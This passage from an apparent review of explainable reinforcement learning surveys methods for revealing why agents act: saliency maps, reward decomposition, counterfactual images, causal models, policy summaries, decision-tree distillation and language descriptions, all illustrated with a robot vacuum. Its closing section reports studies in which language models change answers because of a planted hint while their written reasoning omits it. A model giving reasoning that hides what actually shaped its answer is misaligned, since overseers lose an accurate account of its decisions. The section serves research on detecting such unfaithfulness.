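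The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when the enemies were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

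These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they cannot show how often such explanations are wrong. They also don't show that the maps measured the wrong thing. An agent may really respond to a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left, in which case a map that changes with the tunnel's position is accurate. The error came from interpreting a highlighted patch of pixels as a human idea such as "tunnel". Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which then need an experiment. The robot vacuum's teacher can easily run one by putting a pale rug in the same place and seeing whether the robot crosses it.

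### A separate forecast for each kind of reward

An ordinary Q-value adds everything the agent expects into one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each kind of reward c, so that

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but a teacher can compare two actions part by part. For example, the robot vacuum might have rewards for cleaning, saving its battery and avoiding drops.

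| Kind of reward | Cross the rug | Go round | Advantage of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Battery | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Drop | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| Total | −3 | 1 | +4 |

The last column, shown as a bar chart, is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. Going round the rug is worse for both cleaning and the battery. Without the drop term, crossing would beat going round by 3 to 1, and the robot would cross. The teacher can see that the rug lies flat on the floor, so the robot must be mistaking it for a drop. Someone who had only watched the robot might have thought it was avoiding work.

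A bar chart with one bar for each part of the reward can be hard to read when there are many parts, and the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Going round has two disadvantages of 1 each, cleaning and the battery. The advantage from the drop term alone exceeds their total, so the teacher needs to see only that bar. The full definition also includes the fewest disadvantages that make every advantage in the set necessary, which here means either cleaning or the battery.

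The comparison is faithful only if all the parts describe the same future. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives the reward r_c, Juozapaitis and colleagues' algorithm, drQ, shifts Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in s′

and γ is the discount for one step of delay. Every part therefore assumes that the agent will next do what is best overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts converge to their correct values if the agent keeps them in a table and continues to try every action. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in a small grid world the networks' values came very close to the exact ones.

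An earlier algorithm, HRA, calculates each part's forecast as if the agent will do what is best for that part alone. In the grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and kept moving right into a wall. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the attempt. For a move to the right, the treasure part's forecast still included the treasure, discounted to 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, and the gold part's forecast included gold the agent could fetch. If the gold part's forecast was 9, moving right would have looked worth 23.85. The agent stayed at the wall and got neither. A teacher shown these forecasts would have thought the agent was about to fetch the gold.

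Good performance therefore does not show that an agent with a decomposed reward accurately forecasts each part of that reward. For example, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that HRA learned about as well as an agent with an undecomposed reward in a driving simulation, but its separate forecasts may still have been inaccurate.

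Juozapaitis and colleagues used the method to examine agents that land a simulated spacecraft. Near the ground, the decision depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for approaching the landing pad. The researchers had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most. They also noticed large positive forecasts for rewards that could only be negative, and traced this error to the training software. The error would have been hard to find in a single forecast of the total reward.

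The main limitation for a teacher is that a forecast does not show its cause. The drop term of −6 could come from the robot's sensor, a feature that confuses dark surfaces with drops, or a hole marked on an old map. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) helps narrow down the cause by computing a separate saliency map for each kind of reward. If blurring the rug changes the drop term, the robot's current view of the rug is at least part of the cause.

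The timing is also unclear. If a fall gives a reward of −10 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a term of −6 could mean a 60% chance of falling on the next move or a certain fall ten moves after that. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the forecast by time step to show when the agent expects a reward and how large. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) likewise explains a single action by the sequence of outcomes the agent can expect from it.

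Someone also has to divide the reward into parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns each part separately, with a short name. This works when the reward has a formula. But a teacher who presses a button for good or bad gives one number without a reason, so an agent that learns only from such ratings has no formula to divide.

The method also works best with agents that choose actions by their Q-values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate side by side. Developers can use the separate estimates to find out why learning has failed, but a teacher should be careful about treating them as the policy's reasons. In the CoinRun experiments, the value estimate depended on the wall at the end of the level, while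 the policy simply moved right.

### The smallest change that would alter the action

The teacher could also ask what would have to be different for the robot to cross. If the answer is a picture of the same room with a paler rug, the rug's darkness must have stopped it. If the rug is unchanged but a chair is missing in the picture, the robot was avoiding the chair. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) produce such pictures for Atari agents in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Each picture shows a counterfactual state, which differs as little as possible from the actual state but leads the agent to choose a different action.

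Changing pixels directly tends to produce noise, so Olson and colleagues work with the agent's internal description of the image. They first record the agent playing for 25 million steps and train several networks on the recording:

- One network compresses the agent's internal description into a space in which small movements usually lead to other descriptions that the agent could plausibly have.
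- An encoder compresses the image itself. Its training removes information that would help another network predict the agent's action.
- A generator rebuilds the image from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities, because the compressed image no longer contains what they depend on.

To find out what would make the agent take action a′, the method starts at the point z₀ that represents the agent's current description and looks for a point z that minimises

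‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)),

where π(z, a′) is the probability of a′ at that point. The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes a′ more likely. The generator then draws an image from the new action probabilities, and the teacher sees it beside the original with the differences highlighted.

Olson and colleagues trained an agent to play Space Invaders with its own ship hidden from it. The ship never moved in this agent's counterfactual pictures, but it sometimes did in a normal agent's, because the ship's position affected what that agent did. The method could therefore reveal that something obvious to a person had no influence on the agent.

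The counterfactual pictures are not always realistic. Thirty people rated images on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The counterfactual pictures averaged 4.00, compared with 4.97 for real screens and 1.93 for pictures from a stripped-down version of the method. In another game, the generator once drew two submarines where there could only be one.

A realistic picture isn't necessarily a faithful explanation, though. The search ensures that a′ is likely at the point z, but the agent might not choose a′ when it receives the finished picture. A designer could check by running the agent on the picture. But Olson and colleagues point out that tiny changes no person would notice can make an agent switch actions, so passing this check doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

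Recorded images are realistic, but may differ too much from the original. Olson and colleagues also searched the 25 million recorded steps for the most similar moment at which the agent had acted differently, but often nothing similar existed. In one result for the agent that could not see its ship, the ship had moved, which concealed the fault the explanation was meant to reveal.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later method, GANterfactual-RL, which treats the images that lead to each action as a separate style and translates an image from one action's style to another's. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of this kind only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Real-world images, such as a photograph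 of a living room, have far more detail to redraw than a Space Invaders screen.

### The consequences of the alternative

A contrastive explanation compares what the agent did with the foil, an alternative the teacher has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) produces such explanations by simulating both. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and the user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up.

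Their method first turns the user's question into a second policy, the foil. It does this by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested. The bonus is just large enough that the foil chooses those actions near the current state, and it fades with distance from that state. The method then simulates both the agent's policy and the foil with a transition model, which predicts the next state after each action. Classifiers translate the simulated states into conditions and outcomes that a designer has named, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". Finally, the method removes whatever the two simulations have in common and reports the rest. In the rug example, both routes lead to the dirt, so the answer would mention only that crossing the rug ends in a fall, or that going round it takes longer.

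The transition model determines which of these the teacher hears. If the robot learned the model from its own readings in a house where the only dark areas were stairwells, the simulation would probably predict a fall at the rug, which is false but reveals the robot's mistake. If a designer supplied an accurate simulator, it would predict a safe and shorter crossing. The teacher would then learn that the rug is safe but not why the robot avoided it, because a model can explain an agent's mistake only if it contains that mistake.

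Van der Waa and colleagues showed example explanations to 82 people, who tended to prefer those about the policy to those about a single action. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared complete and contrastive descriptions of whole policies. Complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive description leaves out what the reader already knows, but the reader has to remember the policy used for comparison.

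*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts six works that compare the agent's sequence of actions with an alternative one. Some start from the user's question, while others search for an alternative automatically. Earlier work looked for a better outcome by changing no more than a set number of actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this idea to actions that vary continuously, such as the speed of a motor.

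### A causal model of the task

Simulation shows what an action would lead to, but not the chain of causes that connects the two. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, show this chain with an action influence model. A designer draws a graph of the variables that matter, with arrows to show which variables affect which others and under what action. During training, the method fits an equation to each arrow or group of arrows, using the agent's recorded experience. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) notes that such a model can have an equation for every pair of action and variable. Madumal and colleagues' agent for the strategy game StarCraft II has four actions and nine variables, so its model could need up to 36 equations.

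To answer "why this action?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports the first effect and the last cause before the reward, and leaves out the steps in between. To answer "why not that one?", it uses the equations to find the conditions that would have made the other action the right choice, and reports how they differ from the actual conditions.

In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent had one depot, and the model calculated that the agent would have built a barracks if it had had three. The answer is therefore that the agent built the depot to increase its number of depots, which allow a larger army and so help it reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

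Madumal and colleagues found that, with simple linear equations, the model correctly predicted the agent's next action 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous. They then asked 120 people to watch the StarCraft agent and predict what it would do in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, so giving that answer every time would score 8. People averaged 8.53 with no explanation, 8.97 when shown which variables an action was likely to increase, and 10.90 with causal explanations. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

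Predictive accuracy is some evidence of faithfulness, but the agent does not use the graph when it acts. The equations describe the effects of actions in the game, and the method assumes that the agent chooses its actions accordingly. Madumal and colleagues list the need for a hand-drawn graph as a weakness, and it is a serious one for a teacher. The designer of a vacuum cleaner would probably include drops and collisions in the graph but might not think to include the floor's colour. The answer would show that the robot registered a drop at the rug if "drop" in the graph meant the robot's own cliff reading, but would not include a drop if the word meant a real change in height.

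### Answers in the teacher's words

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent's decisions in the teacher's vocabulary instead of the designer's. People name the concepts they think matter, and a separate classifier learns to recognise each one in the agent's data. The method then uses these concepts to explain why a plan the teacher proposed would fail or be worse than the agent's.

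In a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Six students played a similar version, in which the switch only affected the penalty for pushing, and named 25 concepts, of which the researchers used 18. For each concept, the researchers wrote a script that found an average of about 216 examples in the game, and they used other game states as counterexamples. They trained a neural network for each concept on 70% of the examples, and the networks averaged 99.46% accuracy on the rest. For Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the researchers chose ten concepts per screen themselves and trained simpler classifiers on the contents of the game's memory.

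If the teacher's plan fails at some action, the method looks for a precondition, a concept that has to be true for the action to work. It starts with all the concepts that were false when the action failed, including negatives such as "no skull on the left". It then samples nearby states in which the same action works and rejects any concept that is false in one of them.

Suppose the robot vacuum's teacher has named "rug", "stairs", "drop" and "pale floor", and the robot's own model of the task predicts failure if it drives forward onto the dark rug. Four concepts are false in that state and could be the missing precondition: "stairs ahead", "drop ahead", "pale floor ahead" and "no rug ahead". "No drop ahead" is ruled out because it is true under the teacher's meaning of "drop", which the classifier uses. The method then samples a state in which the robot successfully drives onto a pale rug.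 "Stairs ahead", "drop ahead" and "no rug ahead" are also false in that state, so the method rejects them. The teacher learns from the remaining concept, "pale floor ahead", that the robot will only drive onto a pale floor.

If the teacher had not thought to name the floor's colour, the method would have rejected every concept and reported that the vocabulary was insufficient. That report is a useful sign that the robot is relying on something the teacher has not considered.

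Each explanation has a confidence value, which is the probability that the concept really is a precondition. A real precondition is true every time the action works, while an irrelevant concept is true only as often as usual. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the concept is usually true in a fraction p of states, then after n successful actions with the concept true, the confidence is

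1 / (1 + pⁿ).

If half of all floors were pale, ten successful moves onto pale floor would raise the confidence to 0.999. If 99% were pale, ten moves would raise it only to 0.525, because the robot would have driven mostly on pale floors anyway.

The same difficulty arose in the experiments. For three of the four failed plans in Montezuma's Revenge, the average confidence was only about 0.50, because the right concept was true almost everywhere. The method still chose correctly in all four cases because it had ruled out the alternatives. Sreedharan and colleagues propose giving only explanations whose confidence exceeds a threshold, but a threshold of 0.6 would have suppressed these three correct explanations. The full calculation also allows for classifier errors, which in some early runs had eliminated the right concept. It treats the concepts as independent, although many of the concepts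 people named overlapped.

When a plan would work but cost too much, the method finds the lowest cost an action can have while a given concept is true. It might report that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

Sreedharan and colleagues used the Sokoban game with the switch to compare their explanations with saliency maps. When students tried to push the box too early, the game ended and they saw either the missing precondition or a saliency map. Those who saw the precondition took 44 seconds on average to solve the game, while those who saw the map took 134 seconds. The maps highlighted the switch but did not show that it had to be on.

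This experiment measured how well people understood the game's rules, not how well they understood an agent. The researchers produced the plans by playing the games themselves, so the explanations did not concern choices an agent had learned to make. The method also assumes that the agent reasons correctly from its own model of the task. If its policy departs from that model, the explanation may be true of the model but wrong about the policy. Scripts labeled the classifiers' training examples using the games' internal data. In a home, someone would have to label the examples, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sharing databases of common concepts to reduce that work.

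A classifier's failure to learn a concept can also be useful to the teacher. At the glass door, a classifier given only the robot's range readings could do no better than guess whether there was glass in the doorway. The teacher would then know, before giving any feedback about the glass, that the readings did not show whether it was there.

### Which differences each method can expose

The agent's sensors, features and memory can each differ from the teacher's. The methods vary in which of these differences they can reveal.

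| Method | Sensors | Features | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Cannot highlight what the sensors missed | Shows where the input matters, but not what it means to the agent | Can show when memory matters, but not what it contains |
| Reward decomposition | Only through a wrong forecast | Only through a wrong forecast | Only through a wrong forecast |
| Counterfactual state | Can show that an object has no influence | Can show which change in appearance matters | No, because it redraws only the current image |
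| Contrastive outcomes | Only if the simulation uses the agent's readings | Only for outcomes that a designer named | Only if the simulation includes the agent's memory |
| Causal model | Only if the variables are the agent's readings | Only for variables in the graph | Only if the graph includes remembered values |
| Concept translation | Yes, if a classifier cannot learn the concept | Yes, and it can detect a missing concept | Possible with classifiers that read a history, but untested |

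Memory is the hardest of the three to expose. Greydanus and colleagues shrank an agent's memory values by 1% and measured the change in its output. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary because any disturbance might matter more at that moment.

A teacher can sometimes find the source of an error by combining an explanation with a simple experiment. Suppose the robot's drop term is −6 at the dark rug, and the owner replaces the rug with a pale one. If the term stays at −6, the robot is probably relying on a hole marked on its map, and someone should clear the map. If the term rises to zero, the cause was the robot's reading of the dark surface. A designer can then compare the raw sensor signals over the rug and the stairs. If they are 60 and 10, the signals differ but the robot's features don't preserve the difference,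 so better features or more training could help. If the signals are the same and the robot has no other way to distinguish the rug from the stairs, the teacher should not praise it for crossing the rug, because it would also learn to drive onto the stairs.

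## Explaining a whole policy

Knowing why the robot turned at the dark rug does little to help the teacher predict what it will do at the stairs, at a glass door or when its battery runs low. To decide what to correct next, the teacher needs some idea of the policy as a whole. Watching the robot would be a slow way to get one, because it spends most of its time crossing bare floor.

### Choosing which moments to show

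One way to save time is to show only the moments that matter. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, make a short video summary of an agent from the states in which its choice of action makes the most difference. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates this gap at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips. Once the summary is full, the algorithm adds a new state only if its gap is larger than the smallest gap in the summary, and it removes the clip with that smallest gap. Amir and Amir kept five clips from 50 simulated games in their experiments. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the important state, and the algorithm waited 50 steps after choosing a state before it considered another.

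Suppose the robot vacuum can drive forward or turn away at each of four places, and the summary has room for two clips. Like the doorway robot, the vacuum cannot tell a closed glass door from an open doorway, and nearly every doorway it has encountered was open.

| Place | Robot's Q-value: forward | Robot's Q-value: turn away | Robot's gap | Gap with correct Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | −8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
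| Dark rug | −3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Closed glass door | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Pale floor | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The summary will show the stairs and the rug, so the teacher will see the robot turn away from a harmless rug and can correct it. But the summary will leave out the glass door, where the robot makes its worst mistake, although correct Q-values would have put the door first. The summary tends to include mistakes caused by imaginary dangers, because these widen the gap, and to omit dangers that the Q-values don't reflect.

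This is a particular problem in interactive reinforcement learning, because the teacher works with the agent while its Q-values are still poor. If they all start at zero, every gap is zero too. No later state can then displace an earlier one, so the summary is the first five clips the algorithm came across.

Amir and Amir used such opening clips as a baseline in a test with 40 people. Participants compared Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games, and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of picking the better agent were 12 times as high as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips. The opening clips misled participants when they compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

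People clearly preferred the HIGHLIGHTS summaries to the baselines for the strongest agent, but not for the two weaker ones. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents had fewer skills to show, or that HIGHLIGHTS selected the wrong moments because these agents' Q-values were less accurate. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They may have thought a summary was sufficient because they didn't know what it had left out.

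A summary can also contain near-duplicate clips, such as five views of the same staircase. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold for the hardest pair of agents, those with 200 and 400 games of training. It made no significant difference for the other pairs.

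The gap works less well when an agent has many actions. If a robot arm could always throw whatever it was holding, throwing would be a terrible choice in nearly every state. The gap would then mostly measure how bad throwing is, even though the arm would never do it. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore also looks for other kinds of revealing moments, and notes that the largest gaps tend to show the agent at its best. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents by selecting states in which they would act differently. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list HIGHLIGHTS among the tools that could shorten each round of teaching, but the Pac-Man experiments tested people's ability to choose an agent, not to teach one.

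### Copying the policy into a tree

With a summary, the teacher has to work out the rule behind the clips. Distillation is meant to provide the rule by training a simple model, such as a decision tree, to copy a neural network's choices. The first branch of a tree for the robot vacuum might turn the robot away if the reflected light is below 100. Anyone reading that branch could see that it covers dark rugs as well as stairs.

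VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, builds the tree in rounds:

1. The network acts in the environment, and the algorithm records the states it meets and the actions it chooses.
2. The algorithm draws a sample from these records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
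3. The tree acts in the environment. Its mistakes lead to new states, and the algorithm records what the network would have done in each of them.
4. The algorithm adds these records to the old ones, fits a new tree and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state in step 2 is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the network's expected reward from that state. If the network always takes its best action, V(s) equals the highest Q-value, so the weight is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses. Suppose the records contain 99 moments on pale floor, with a gap of 0.2 each, and one at the stairs, with a gap of 9. The stairs then make up 9/(99 × 0.2 + 9) ≈ 31% of the sample instead of 1%, so the tree is much more likely to choose the right action there. In Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while an earlier method without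 the weighting needed 7,967.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees could be smaller and perform equally well, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares trees with other simple forms, including linear formulas and very small networks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where a tree gives an action. How much performance a tree loses depends heavily on the task.

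| Task | Source | Size limit or size of tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Running (half-cheetah) | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Running (half-cheetah) | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
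| Walking on two legs | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

The two half-cheetah trees copied different networks, so their rewards are not directly comparable. But a tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a teacher to read as an explanation.

Reward is a poor measure of faithfulness. The spacecraft tree earned much more reward than the network it was copying, so it must have been behaving differently. Fidelity is a more direct measure. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. But fidelity can be high even when the tree makes a serious mistake. In the example with 99 moments on pale floor and one at the stairs, a "tree" that always drove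 forward would have a fidelity of 99% but still fall down the stairs.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. The tree scored perfectly in all 50 test games, but when they checked it mathematically against every allowed starting position, they found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake. They repaired the tree by adding a rule at the top, then proved that it never lost. Nobody could check the network in the same way, which is a good reason to let the tree control the agent. But the tree would have misled a teacher who was training the network, by showing a fault the network didn't have.

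The tree's inputs may also differ from the network's. The Pong network worked from screen images, but its tree used measurements such as the ball's position and speed. Such a tree can describe the network's behaviour accurately without revealing anything about the network's features. If a designer built the vacuum's tree from labels such as "stairs" and "rug", the tree would have separate branches for the two, and the reader would not learn that the robot had confused them.

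Ringer and Tokic make trees easier to read by pruning them. Their most successful method removes the branches that the agent uses least, then restores any whose removal lowers the reward too much. For one lunar lander, cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced its reward from 89.8% of the network's to 78.4%. The decline was uneven, and a version with 126 leaves earned only 62.1%. The check on reward protects a rarely used branch only if the test runs include the situation it handles. If the runs took place in a house without stairs, for example, the method could remove the branch for stairs. Ringer and Tokic didn't test whether people understood the smaller trees better, and they acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability.

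### Describing a policy in words

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers people's questions about a robot's policy in ordinary language. It works with hand-written rules, tables of Q-values and deep reinforcement learning. A designer names the robot's actions and provides predicates, which are yes-or-no descriptions such as "near the stairs" or "battery low". If someone asks when a robot vacuum turns round, the system looks for a combination of predicates that is true in the states where the vacuum turns round and false in the others.

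Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out two problems with this approach. Someone has to link the agent's actions to words beforehand, and the answers go out of date if the policy changes, as it does throughout interactive learning. They instead take the words from the instructions the teacher gave during training.

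They tried it on a simulated spacecraft that had to land on the left, in the centre or on the right. The instructions were "fall to the left", "fall straight down" and "fall to the right", coded as −1, 0 and 1. Nobody told the agent what these meant. The method assumes that the agent was more likely to be following instructions in episodes that earned a high reward, so it keeps only the best episodes. For each moment in them, it calculates how the state changed over the next n steps:

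Δs = sₜ₊ₙ − sₜ.

It then sorts these changes into groups of similar movements and, within each group, averages the instructions given at the start of each change. If one group contained 30 changes that started with the instruction "right" and 10 that started with "straight down", its average would be 0.75. Finally, it rescales the averages to run from −1 to 1.

The method announces what the agent is about to do by simulating the current policy for n steps, finding the group that the resulting movement belongs to and reporting that group's number. It runs a new simulation for each announcement, so the announcements reflect the current policy even while it is still changing. They can also express degrees, such as "somewhat to the right", that were not among the original instructions.

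Nine students watched the first 20 frames of 20 landings and predicted where the craft would come down 60 frames later. Five of them also saw the announcements. The groups differed significantly on only two landings. On one, the craft swerved unexpectedly to the right, and the announcements helped. On the other, it drifted gently to the left, but the announcements stayed near zero and people expected it to fall straight down. Fukuchi and colleagues attribute this to the groups of movements, most of which represented movement to the right. About one in 20 comparisons would usually pass the 5% threshold by chance, so the experiment provides little evidence either way. The "teacher" was a formula that chose the instruction from the craft's position. The simulation used the game's own engine, so it forecast the craft's movements better than a real robot would.

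The method can only use words that the teacher has used. The lander's reward also depended on its speed, tilt and fuel, but it had no instructions about these, so it could never announce that it was about to come down too fast. The words also stand for the agent's movements, not for what it perceived. Suppose the vacuum's teacher called out "stairs!" whenever the robot neared the staircase, and the robot learned to back away. The method would link "stairs" to backing away, so the robot would announce "stairs" before backing away from the dark rug or from a chair, and the teacher could not tell from the word that it had mistaken the rug for stairs. This method always picks the nearest expression it has, whereas Sreedharan and colleagues' method could report that the teacher's vocabulary was insufficient.

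A language model can describe a policy with a much larger vocabulary. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) wrote rules that turn each of an agent's observations and actions into a sentence, collected the sentences from 50 episodes and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the policy. One of their agents had to find a key and unlock a door, but could see only a 3 × 3 patch of the grid. According to the summary, the agent's decisions depended heavily on its immediate field of vision. This is useful for a teacher, who might not realise from a video of the whole grid how little of it the agent could see. The language model could identify this dependence because the sentences described the agent's own view.

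But the language model had no access to the agent's network, so it could only guess at reasons from the agent's behaviour. One summary included the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all three experts who assessed it rejected. Based on experts' ratings, the summaries had a precision of 0.82, with partly correct points counted as half.

Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. About three quarters (75.5%) found the text better for understanding the agent, and one participant praised it for explaining why the agent turned unexpected corners. Yet when people matched summaries to agents, those who read the text and those who watched the video did not differ significantly in accuracy for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, the readers were significantly more confident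 in their answers.

### Teaching the policy to people

People may also understand a policy better if they practise predicting it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, in which pupils find and correct the mistake in a wrong answer.

The lessons used two small grid worlds. In one, a robot taxi had to deliver a package while avoiding mud and using recharge stations. In the other, a robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its journey. Participants saw neutral shapes in place of things like mud, so they couldn't guess the penalties from the pictures.

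Each demonstration narrows down what the robot's reward could be. Suppose every step costs 1. If the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the mud must cost at least 2. If it drives through the mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps, the mud can cost no more than 4. In general, a demonstrated route rules out all reward weights w that do not satisfy

wᵀ(μ\* − μ) ≥ 0,

where μ\* contains the feature totals for the route shown and μ those for an alternative.

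All participants saw the same demonstrations and received feedback on their wrong answers, but they practised in different ways:

- The control group predicted the robot's route in a new grid.
- The self-explanation group did the same and wrote down their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan chose these routes from the most common mistakes in an earlier study.

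Of the 39 people who took the first test, 30 returned for a second one 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan had six hypotheses about how the groups would differ in performance, retention, understanding and effort, and the results supported none of them. The number of correct routes did not differ significantly between the groups on the first test (p = 0.528) or the second (p = 0.873). From the first test to the second, the average number rose in both experimental groups and fell in the control group. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.590). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return for the second test, compared with two in each of the other groups.

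The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Narayan estimates it would have needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have done the exercise meant to help them. In the two groups that gave explanations, the 15 people who mostly reasoned about costs and rewards generally did better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. The study can't show whether that style of reasoning helped, or whether people who were good at the task tended to use it.

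These lessons assume that the person and the robot describe the world with the same features. The taxi registered mud wherever the participant saw a yellow square. Someone applying the same reasoning to the vacuum's detour would conclude that the robot was heavily penalized for crossing rugs, not that it had mistaken the rug for a drop. More demonstrations with dark rugs would strengthen this wrong conclusion.

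### Agents that write out their reasons

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A teacher can read this reasoning without a tree, a list of predicates or a saliency map, but it may not be faithful to how the agent reached its decision.

In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, it has left out something that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that studies from 2023 and 2025 often found this omission. It also describes 2026 research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the comparison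 used only hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Another test is to alter the reasoning itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 leading models and counted a step as necessary if the answer changed. It also tested whether one step alone was enough to produce the answer. For most general-purpose models, removing a step seldom changed the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of its steps were necessary, and a single step was enough at most 2% of the time. On medical questions, only 24% of its steps were necessary. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of steps were necessary on school mathematics problems.

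Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the percentages may not apply to the agents people teach today. The variation between tasks is probably more informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. A teacher therefore has more reason to trust the steps in a long calculation than the agent's stated reason for avoiding a rug, because the agent could have avoided the rug without writing anything.

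Even if every written step is necessary, the reasoning may be incomplete. A model's answer could depend on all of its written arithmetic and also on the professor's remark. Removing steps can't detect the remark's influence, because it tests only what the model wrote.

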